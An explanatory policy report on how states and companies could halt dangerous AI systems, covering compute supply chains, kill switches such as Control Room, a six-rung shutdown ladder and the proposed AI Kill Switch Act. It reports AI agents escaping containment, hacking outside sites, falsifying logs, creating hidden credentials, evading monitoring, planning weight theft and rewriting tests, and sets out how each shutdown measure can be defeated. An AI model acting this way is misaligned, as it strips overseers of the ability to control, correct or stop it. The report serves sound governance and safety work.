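# Stopping dangerous AI training or deployment: the tools open to states and international bodies, and who controls them

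## What has to be stopped, and who is able to stop it

Stopping an AI system means interrupting the computers that build it or run it. Governments can order the developer to suspend a model, restrict access to cloud services or chips, have a data centre's power cut, agree with other states on a worldwide stop or, at the extreme, attack another state's project. Calls for such powers grew louder in 2026. That year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, autonomous AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke out of containment and probed or hacked outside platforms, including government websites. Lawmakers mostly asked for a "kill switch". Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that nobody had made clear who would use the switch, what it would shut off, or when that would be justified. What it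 would shut off depends on what an AI model physically is and where it runs.

### Training, post-training and inference

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights set the strength of the connections in a neural network, a layered program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Running the trained model is called inference. Both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which engineers often count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

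Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training on this scale is hard to hide and slow, so an authority that wants to stop it has few sites to find and, for an emergency, plenty of time. Many proposals therefore target chips. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that large numbers of chips are detectable, easy to count and come from a concentrated supply chain.

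Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. It needs far less hardware than pre-training but more human labour. It can also be cheap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning one of its models on the outputs of a stronger one, though it did not report what the pre-training had cost. A rule that applies only above a very large compute threshold would miss work on that scale. To restrict post-training, a government has to control who holds the model's weights or monitor much smaller computing jobs.

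Inference (running a model for its users) is even harder to locate, because it needs only a fraction of the compute that training did. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that a finished system can therefore run in many more places than could have trained it, and that these places are smaller and harder to spot. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat restricting training, post-training and inference as three separate capacities. They note that controls on training become much less relevant once someone has trained a dangerous model.

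The stages overlap more than this description suggests. Reward-based post-training repeatedly runs the model and lets it act, so a model can do damage before its release. OpenAI's escaped agents, for example, were still in testing. Since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. New methods of spreading training across several sites have also made some projects less dependent on one huge facility. The large, visible training run is still the easiest thing to stop, but it accounts for a shrinking part of what makes a model dangerous.

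### From the chip factory to the user

Take one closed model, meaning a model whose developer keeps the weights to itself, and follow it along the chain.

AI training and deployment depend on chips, which are made in plants called fabs. According to Barnett and colleagues, only dozens of fabs in the world are advanced enough to matter. Their operators could stop production, which would limit future models, but today's models could keep running on chips already installed.

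The finished chips go mostly to cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The best-known developers largely rent their compute from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's comes primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. So a cloud company can usually interrupt a frontier model without the developer's consent by closing an account or switching off machines.

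Those machines are in a data centre, which may belong to another firm that leases space and power to several tenants (colocation). The data centre's operator can shut down servers. The electricity utility can cut the power and network carriers can cut the connections, but neither has any particular reason to know which model is running inside or who else depends on the building.

The developer has the most precise control. It can end a single job, withdraw one model while leaving the others running, or revoke one customer's access. Deployers, the businesses that build products on top of many of these models, can switch off their own products. Users can do little more than close a session.

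*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term "intervention owner" for the party with technical control over a given means of stopping a system, and stresses that this may not be the technology's developer or owner. In a scenario from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the model's original developer no operational control over the agent or the hardware. If the agent starts breaking into the systems of hospitals and utilities, the original developer can't shut it down, but the data centre operator can once someone has identified which data centre it is running in.

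A copied model would also have many places to run, because much of the world's AI hardware is outside the best-known AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

### Open-weight release

Everything in that chain depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. Some developers publish them instead, and anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines. The benefit of these open-weight models is that researchers can examine them directly, and people with little money can build on models they could not afford to train.

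Releasing a model's weights openly removes most actors' ability to intervene. The developer can no longer withdraw the model, since every downloader has a complete copy, and it can't make users install a fix. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to determined ones. Users who hold the weights can also remove safeguards more easily, by retraining the model not to refuse requests. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft, although research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

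How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. Since January 2026 the most capable ones have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Some open models don't need a data centre. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top-of-the-range gaming chip, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be longer, because developers tend to tune small models to the tests. If those gaps persist, a government that shuts down a closed model because of its capabilities will have a matter of months before a model with similar scores is free to download. It would have to use that time to stop the open release as well, or to prepare for it.

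### Four situations that call for a stop

The simplest case is a training run that looks too dangerous to finish. The company and its buildings are known, so the developer or its cloud provider can be ordered to stop the run. Cutting off users would not help, because an unfinished model has no users.

When someone misuses a deployed model, that person is the one who has to be stopped. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest narrow measures, such as blocking the offender's network address or restricting access to the interface through which outside software calls the model. Switching off the whole data centre would also stop the offender, but it would cut off every other customer there too. An order against the developer's next training run would not affect the offender.

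A system may also have to be stopped because it is outside its operator's control. Colgan and colleagues use a definition of loss of control from RAND, an American policy research organisation: situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a stricter definition, under which the system operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The report's experts judged in February 2026 that current systems were not capable of that. OpenAI's agents arguably met RAND's definition for a time without meeting the stricter one. A government can order the owner of a misused system to act, but after a loss of control the nominal owner may be willing to act and unable to, because the system holds passwords nobody knows about or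 has copies running elsewhere. Blocking one customer's account would then do little.

A government can't stop a rival state's project by domestic order. It can only use persuasion, agreement, denial of chips, or force. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that the British government gave a similar reason for rejecting a national kill switch, saying that blocking models at home would not stop anyone from building or misusing them elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned only just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, but a Chinese project that worried Washington could run on that share, which American orders don't cover.

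Officials may not know at first which of these they are facing. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the agent extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives its operator falsified logs, so its activity looks like ordinary crime to outsiders.

### Kill switch, off-switch and halt

People use "kill switch" for everything from unplugging a server to a worldwide ban, which causes much of the disagreement about whether one is possible. It helps to distinguish three terms.

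A kill switch is a mechanism that quickly stops or limits one AI system or one facility. The idea comes from industrial safety, where refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that stop a process when conditions turn hazardous. OpenAI announced a kill switch for its own research, called Control Room, in November 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026), every research job that requests output from a model must first register and receive an identifying number. The software running the model checks that number with Control Room before it fulfils a request. Once a person or a monitoring system has marked the job as stopped, the check fails and the output ends within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of traffic. Output also stops if Control Room itself breaks down. The mechanism depends on OpenAI running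 the software that makes the check, so it would not stop a stolen copy of the weights on someone else's server.

An off-switch is much larger. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, use the term for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI activity worldwide. It would have to cover systems and companies that the authority has never dealt with, in countries that may not want to cooperate. Using the off-switch would bring about a halt, meaning a sustained stop to specified AI activities, which they think might last decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also separates the ability to restrict AI development from the decision to use it.

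MIRI's researchers think the present course of AI development will probably end in human extinction, and they want it halted. A government doesn't have to agree with them to accept their case for an off-switch. It could want the ability to halt AI development and hope never to need it, much as it might keep a power to close its airspace. Building the off-switch takes years of preparation by many parties, and a kill switch at one company, however fast, is only a small part of it.

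Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is probably technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a global one is almost impossible. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected to the "kill switch" metaphor, calling it reductive to boil so many interconnected technologies down to a single switch. That is a fair complaint about the politics, but it has less force against a mechanism like Control Room, which does one limited job.

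### What to ask of any tool

Feldgoise and colleagues write that, before issuing a shutdown order, an official would need to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. Judging a tool before any incident occurs requires a slightly different set of questions.

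1. Who operates it? The answer is a particular company or agency with its hands on the equipment, and it may not want to act. Vermeer's sharpest point to Hall was that the incentives work against using a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown costs a company money and its place in the race.
2. Under what authority? Being able to cut a connection and being legally entitled, or obliged, to do so are separate matters. A government may have the power to order something that only a private firm can carry out.
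3. How fast does it work, counting from the decision to the moment the system stops? A technical delay of 35 seconds is irrelevant if a court needs a week to approve the order.
4. What else does it stop? Disconnecting one chip and disconnecting a whole data centre are both "cutting the power", and the data centre may also be serving customers who have nothing to do with the incident.
5. Can it be reversed? A developer can resume a suspended training run from its last saved copy of the weights. Nobody can un-bomb a data centre, so the more permanent the tool, the more certain the authority needs to be before using it. Delay has an irreversible side as well, since weights that get out while officials are still deliberating do not come back.

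## How the responses are ordered from mildest to most drastic

Planners often arrange the ways of stopping an AI system as an escalation ladder, whose rungs run from the mildest and most precise response to the most drastic. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling described graduated steps that let a state show resolve and still leave room to back down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the ladder mainly to keep the response in proportion and settle who has to authorise each step, and less to signal to an opponent.

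### Six rungs, from monitoring to the power grid

In an October 2026 Brown University white paper, Colgan and colleagues rank six responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control, from mildest to most drastic. For each response, they name the parties who would act and the reason it might fail.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
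| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from networks; revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is itself compromised; a court order takes time |
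| 5 | Forced disconnection from networks | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private firms control the routes, one missed route is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

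Credentials are passwords and digital tokens that let a program into other systems. Internet exchanges are sites where separate networks connect.

Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response. But the milder rungs have known weaknesses. In tests, AI agents have shown signs of being able to get around monitoring (rung 1) and have obtained and used accounts that their operators did not know about (rung 2).

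Network disconnection appears at rungs 2 and 5. The physical act is much the same, but at rung 2 the developer or cloud provider chooses to do it, while at rung 5 the government forces a series of other companies to do it. The order therefore reflects compulsion as well as damage, and compulsion is slow. If the companies won't act, Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown and cutting grid power as a weak fallback at best.

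### A licensed model in a leased data centre

Colgan and colleagues apply the ladder to their scenario of the firm that turns a licensed model into a cyber agent. They deliberately chose a fairly modest emergency, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. The obstacles matter in this scenario because the system is only moderately capable and runs somewhere identifiable.

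Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations. Monitoring (rung 1) fails because the firm sees only false records. Revoking credentials (rung 2) fails because the agent has created new ones under the firm's genuine billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what to revoke. Model shutdown (rung 3) fails because the original developer has no control under the licence. The agent also adapts faster than the people defending its victims do.

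That leaves the data centre operator (rung 4), who can switch off the leased machines without understanding anything about the agent. But the operator has to know which machines to switch off and be willing to cut off a paying customer. The customer may protest in good faith, since its own records show nothing wrong. If the operator refuses, officials need a court order. For forced disconnection (rung 5), officials would have to reach every company that carries traffic to the building. After a grid disconnection (rung 6), backup power would probably keep the machines running.

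Each early failure in this story happens because the party at that step lacks information or control, and has little to do with how dangerous the agent is. It would therefore be a mistake to try every step in turn. An official who learned early where the agent was running should go straight to the data centre operator, and should start preparing the court application the same day in case the operator refuses.

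The scenario also depends on the agent staying where it is. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. They think pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

### Narrow and broad versions of the same response

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sort the options by "intervention level" instead. These levels range from the hardware and buildings an AI system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have both surgical and blunt options. For example, a network carrier can temporarily block a single address or cut connections between many addresses.

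A response's rung alone therefore doesn't determine how severe it is. Withdrawing a popular model (rung 3) could interrupt the work of millions of people, whereas cutting the electricity to a single rack of servers might affect only the suspect customer. An official has to specify both the level and how much of it to shut off. The Brown ladder still reasonably ranks the usual version of each response, but a careful shutdown order at a high rung can do less damage than a careless one at a lower rung.

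Gruetzemacher's classes rank responses more directly by the damage they cause. Class 0 covers targeted measures, up to the disruption of a single data centre. Class 1 covers significant restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power and production, with catastrophic side effects that decision-makers accept to prevent something worse. Most of the responses in the Brown scenario would fall within Class 0, because even the drastic ones concern a single building.

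He also thinks officials are unlikely to face a case where they need to restrict only two or three data centres, because an agent that has got beyond one has probably spread to many. If he is right, stopping an agent takes much more drastic measures once it leaves its first site, and officials will seldom need the moderate responses.

### Rules for choosing a response

Under the usual rules, a response should be proportionate to the danger, disrupt as little as possible, be reversible and work fast enough. California's proposals of 16 November 2026 include a version of all four. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat. Their order would take effect immediately, the developer could challenge it in court, and officials would lift it once the imminent danger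 had passed. The proposals are recommendations that the legislature would have to approve.

Choosing a proportionate response requires some way of grading the danger. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, grades loss of control by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun). Its three bands, from mildest to most serious, are "deviation", which causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of a national-level event, "bounded" loss of control, and "strict" loss of control. Persistence matters because a minor incident that is getting harder to stop may deserve a quicker response than a larger one that will not spread.

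The rules also conflict. The least disruptive measure usually requires the most information, such as which of a thousand accounts is causing the trouble, and that information takes time to collect. An official who has only an hour may have to suspend the whole model, even if a week would be enough to find and block the one account.

Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and adversaries. For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for humans to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that are set up in advance and quick to reset. Stock exchanges have them for sudden falls in prices, and nuclear reactors have an automatic emergency shutdown. Breaking the connection ends an accident, but an adversarial system adapts to what its opponents do, so he wants officials to respond to it in deliberate steps, with approval from progressively higher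 levels.

Automatic responses are most attractive where a false alarm would do little harm. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its internal response system after the attack on Hugging Face and aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for his Class 2, because a false alarm there would itself be a catastrophe.

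Proposals also differ on when to switch a system back on. Gruetzemacher would keep each measure against an adversarial system in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, since lifting it sooner would leave everyone facing the same threat again. California would lift an order once the *imminent* danger had passed, which could be earlier. California's standard protects companies from an order that drags on for months, but it's risky against a system that can lie dormant. Any such law should specify what evidence would show that the danger is over.

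### An illustration: the cost of stopping and the cost of waiting

A simple decision rule is to act when the probability of harm times its size exceeds the losses from stopping.

Suppose officials think there is a 2% chance that an alarm is real, and that a real incident would cause $10 billion of damage if nobody stopped it. The expected damage is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million. Suspending the model costs $20 million, so it is worthwhile. Shutting down the whole data centre costs $150 million, which is also less than the expected damage, but there's no reason to spend that much if suspending the model would work. Blacking out the surrounding region costs $1 billion, which is more than the expected damage, so it isn't worthwhile.

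Now suppose a two-day investigation could establish whether the alarm is real. Waiting is tempting, because 98 times out of 100 it would save the cost of a pointless shutdown. The risk is that a real agent copies itself elsewhere in the meantime, after which the shutdown prevents nothing. Write *p* for the probability that the alarm is real, *H* for the harm, *C* for the cost of stopping and *w* for the chance that a real agent copies itself during the wait. Acting now costs *C*. Waiting costs, on average, *p*(*wH* + (1 − *w*)*C*). The two are equal when

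*w* = *C*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(*H* − *C*)).

The $20 million suspension breaks even at a *w* of about 10%. If the chance of copying is higher than that, officials should suspend the model first and investigate afterwards. The $150 million data centre shutdown breaks even at about 75%, so it makes sense to wait unless the agent is very likely to get away. Cheap responses are therefore worth using early, on weak evidence, while expensive ones require better evidence or a situation in which the time to act is quickly running out.

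Gruetzemacher describes such an opportunity, a short period when a capable system has just become independent but still relies on computers that people can identify. Officials may not be free to act during this period. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that getting a court order to disconnect a data centre could take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere. In the example, if the chance of copying is 50%, a compulsory two-day wait costs about $100 million on average, compared with $20 million for an immediate suspension.

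The example also shows why suspending a model might not be in a company's interest even when the public would want it suspended. If the developer would have to pay for only $500 million of the $10 billion damage, its expected loss is $10 million, which is less than the cost of the suspension. California's proposed shutdown power is for this kind of case. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, it would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that have gone wrong.

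The rule works badly at the extremes. Nobody can measure a 2% probability for an event that has never happened, and if the possible harm is human extinction, almost any probability seems to justify almost any shutdown. Gruetzemacher accepts that the threat must exceed the harm a shutdown would cause (*C*), but he points out that the harm from a Class 2 shutdown is nearly certain. It would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He therefore asks for very high confidence before anyone orders one, and concedes that officials may be unlikely to reach it quickly. His more practical suggestion is to reduce *C* in advance by making sure food supplies, medicine and power could withstand an emergency shutdown. Officials would then be more willing to order one when they needed it.

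### What sets off a response

A trigger is the event or finding that permits or requires an intervention. Early triggers tend to be the least reliable signs of danger.

A compute threshold is the earliest trigger for action. Barnett and colleagues propose limits on the compute that developers may use to train a model, along with criteria for deciding which data centres need monitoring. A developer has to assemble the chips before starting a large run, so regulators could learn about the run before the model exists. Counting operations also leaves less room for argument than judging a model's behaviour. But the amount of compute is a weak measure of danger. A threshold would catch large models that turn out to be harmless and miss post-training that takes little compute but can make a smaller model dangerous. Crossing it is therefore a good reason to start monitoring a project, but weak grounds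 for a shutdown without other evidence.

A measured capability is closer to what people are worried about. Barnett and colleagues suggest defining capability levels in advance, such as the ability to replicate autonomously, and attaching a required response to each, such as a halt to development or stronger security. But capabilities are hard to measure. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. Developers do most of the testing, with limited checks by outsiders, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore much stronger evidence than one that finds none.

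Companies can explain away even a clear test result. *Can we just pull the plug?*, published by the advocates behind If Anyone Builds It, who expect advanced AI to end in disaster, says that companies saw AI systems planning to steal their own weights and found reasons to dismiss each case, for instance that the test was contrived. Some of those reasons may have been good. But if the company that would lose money from a halt decides after each result whether it counts, the threshold doesn't constrain it. Setting the response in advance, as Barnett and colleagues propose, would at least make the company explain why it was breaking its own rule.

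An incident is the most convincing trigger and usually the latest. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), these include only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or over $1 billion in theft or damage. Advocates of tighter regulation want to lower the threshold to cover events like the 2026 hackings. Reporting is also slow. The state's November recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours, but that is still as long as the entire investigation in the example above.

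Intelligence is secret or inside information from spies, intercepted messages or employees. It can arrive early, and it may be the only warning of a project whose owners report nothing. Officials may be unable to show it to a judge or another government without exposing the source, and its reliability varies widely. Reliability matters most under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposed regime in which states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance, because a mistaken report could prompt an attack. At home, governments can get better information by protecting the people who provide it. California's experts recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees of AI companies.

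A sensible scheme would use several triggers and require stronger evidence for harsher responses. A planned training run above the compute threshold could bring in monitors, a dangerous test result could delay a release, and an incident could lead to a shutdown. RAND, however, found no consistent approach to escalating risks in the safety frameworks that companies have published.

### An illustration: safeguards that fail together

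Having several responses can make it more likely that one will work, but how much it helps depends on whether they would fail for separate reasons.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are five safeguards and each fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together in 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of incidents. Now suppose that each safeguard still fails 20% of the time overall, but a single cause defeats all five at once in 1% of incidents. All five then fail together about 1% of the time, more than 30 times as often. If the shared cause is present in 10% of incidents, they fail together about 10% of the time. An inspector who tested the safeguards one at a time could not tell these three cases apart, because each safeguard has the same 20% failure rate in all of them.

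Engineers call this a common cause failure. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear disaster, in which the tsunami knocked out external power lines, emergency generators and several backup batteries together.

Colgan and colleagues give a reason to expect something similar with AI. They list four ways in which the responses short of a power cut could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people involved may not agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable system could bring about any of these by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. Unlike a tsunami, an adversarial system would try to make all four happen together.

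Using AI to watch AI may create another shared weakness. OpenAI's new response system relies partly on what Axios calls an AI security guard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research showing that different models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favoured models that resembled it. It also describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus collected 48 versions of one program from five coding agents running on 23 models and found substantial overlap in the failures. The experiment concerned programming errors, so it's only indirect evidence about monitoring, but it is a reason not to assume that a second AI will notice whatever the first one missed.

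The remedy is to use different kinds of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that a technique that fails largely independently of the others is disproportionately valuable, and that researchers should often prefer it to a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. In the illustration, if the shared cause has a 1% chance of occurring, adding a sixth safeguard of the same type leaves the chance of total failure at about 1%. Making one of the original five immune to the shared cause reduces that chance to about 0.2%, even if that safeguard still fails 20% of the time.

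Physical controls are the obvious candidates, since a circuit breaker doesn't run on the developer's software. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on an effective altruism forum, suggests that energy infrastructure could help monitor, slow or shut down AI where the dangerous activity depends on large, visible sites. That is a good argument for keeping rung 6 available despite its weaknesses. But officials still have to decide to use the breaker, and if a system has convinced them that nothing is wrong, they won't use it or any other rung on the ladder.

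### The objection that there is no single plug

Many critics think the phrase "kill switch" is misleading about what officials would be switching off. A factory's emergency button stops one machine in one place. Axios points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but that powerful AI systems run across many computers. The Indian Express (2026) reports that most experts consider kill switches impractical, partly because AI systems rely on data centres around the world, with backup systems that preserve work during an outage.

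Part of the objection to a "kill switch" is to the name, and a ladder of responses deals with that part well because it replaces the single button with a set of measures and lists who controls each one. Supporters of kill switches often mean something like this anyway. Someone who rejects the metaphor can still support the AI Kill Switch Act now before the US Congress. According to DW, the German broadcaster, the bill would have a company disable or throttle several technical processes, with no physical switch involved.

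The objection is harder to answer for systems that really are in many places at once. The Brown scenario involves only one data centre. If an agent is running at twenty sites and can restart itself from any of them, shutting down nineteen achieves very little. Officials need to use the same rung at all twenty sites at nearly the same moment, with different owners and perhaps under different countries' laws, and moving to a higher rung doesn't change that. They can use the ladder to decide what to ask each owner to do, but not to get the owners to act together. Feldgoise and colleagues anticipate the problem when they say that an escaped agent may require a combination of broader switches and more coordination.

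Critics also worry that a shutdown mechanism could itself be dangerous. The Indian Express notes that a switch built into software might give hackers a new way to attack an AI system. A ladder of responses adds to this risk because each extra remote control also needs protection. Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers that disconnect the system if someone tampers with them. OpenAI's Control Room similarly stops output if it breaks down. This approach works well for a research job, where the worst result is usually lost time, but less well for a model that helps run a hospital or payment network, where an attacker could cause an outage just by breaking the switch. Such services would need a way to keep operating without the model before anyone could safely make disconnection the default.

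## Orders to a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a model

The developer of a closed model usually has the most precise control over it, so lawmakers who want a power to stop AI systems tend to start with the developer. In most of their proposals, the government gives the order and the company carries it out, so the order can achieve only as much as the company's own controls allow.

### What a developer can do to a model it hosts

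When a customer runs an AI agent through a developer's hosted service, the agent's software sends the model a request and the model returns an instruction. A program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model with the next request. The developer can interfere with this loop in several ways.

The developer can throttle the model by capping each account's requests, slowing the output or running the model on fewer chips. An agent using the model then continues its task more slowly. This is useful if the agent is acting faster than people can defend against it, but not against a single harmful answer, which does the same damage even if it arrives a little later.

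A developer can disable one capability and leave everything else running, for example by removing the model's access to the web or adding a filter that blocks requests to find flaws in software. Removing a tool is fairly dependable because the tool is a separate program. A filter is less dependable because the model still has the ability, and users may find a way around the filter.

Suspending an account stops one customer, who may come back under another name, and leaves the model running for everyone else. Reverting to an earlier version of the model affects everyone. Customers still have a service, but products that depend on the newer version's abilities may break. Reverting only helps if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault.

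Stopping all inference means the model produces no output for anyone. If cloud companies also host the model for their customers, the developer has to make sure they stop running it too. But if the agent has already installed an ordinary program on somebody's server, that program will keep running because it doesn't need the model.

Ending a training run stops the weights from changing, but staff can still run the last saved copy of the model. Ending the run also doesn't affect versions that customers already use.

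An order to "shut down the model" is ambiguous. Officials who want nothing left running have to order the developer to stop inference for customers and its own staff, end any further training and lock away the weights. Somebody would still have to clean up anything the model left on other people's machines while acting as an agent.

### Who would have to obey the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the means to stop their own systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use those means after certain incidents, acting through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure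 Security Agency. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government could not shut down a system itself and would have no direct access to a developer's servers.

A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates a covered technology, or a system containing one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* predicts that the revenue test will limit the bill mainly to major developers and systems builders.

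Both tests have odd effects if read literally. If a model used 60 million chip-hours of computing and cloud companies charge $2 per chip-hour, the computing is worth $120 million and the model counts. If the price drops to $1.50, the same computing is worth $90 million and the model no longer counts, although it is just as dangerous. The revenue test covers the previous year's revenue from "such technology". If each new model is a separate technology, a model released this spring earned nothing last year, so its developer escapes the bill in the months when people know least about the model. This problem disappears if the words cover a whole family of models, but the bill doesn't settle which reading is right.

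The Secretary could fix much of this, because the bill requires the department to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. Each update would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the relevance of a company's work to national security, and how developers make their weights available. Availability matters for open models because a company that only publishes weights has no service to suspend. If the company also hosts the model, an order would stop only the hosted version.

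### What counts as an incident

The bill would require developers to be able to stop inference, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says developers would also have to be able to throttle their systems, but under the bill's text the Secretary must only consider requiring this. Throttling is on a list of graduated measures that also includes disabling a capability and falling back on an earlier version. If the Secretary decided against requiring these measures, companies would need to maintain only the first four abilities, three of which are fairly blunt.

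The Secretary may issue an emergency order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
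- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Examples of the last kind include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

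Only the second kind requires anyone to have suffered harm. The fourth is extremely broad. If a programmer tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead, it has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. Such annoyances are common. Shutting down a model over one would be unreasonable, and the bill would not allow it, because any action officials order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. But the definition does so little to separate serious cases from trivial ones that officials would have to rely almost entirely on the proportionality requirement to tell them apart.

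An order is harder to justify in cases of deliberate misuse, because a model that does what a criminal asks hasn't resisted shutdown or hidden anything. Officials could wait until the damage reached 10 deaths or $100 million, or argue that the model was pursuing a goal its developer never intended. That argument might succeed, but relying on an untested argument in an emergency would be risky.

### From the order to the courtroom

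Once it receives the order, the company must "as soon as practicable" preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the system did), notify operators and users as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. Homeland Security must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. It must also report the incident and the order to Congress.

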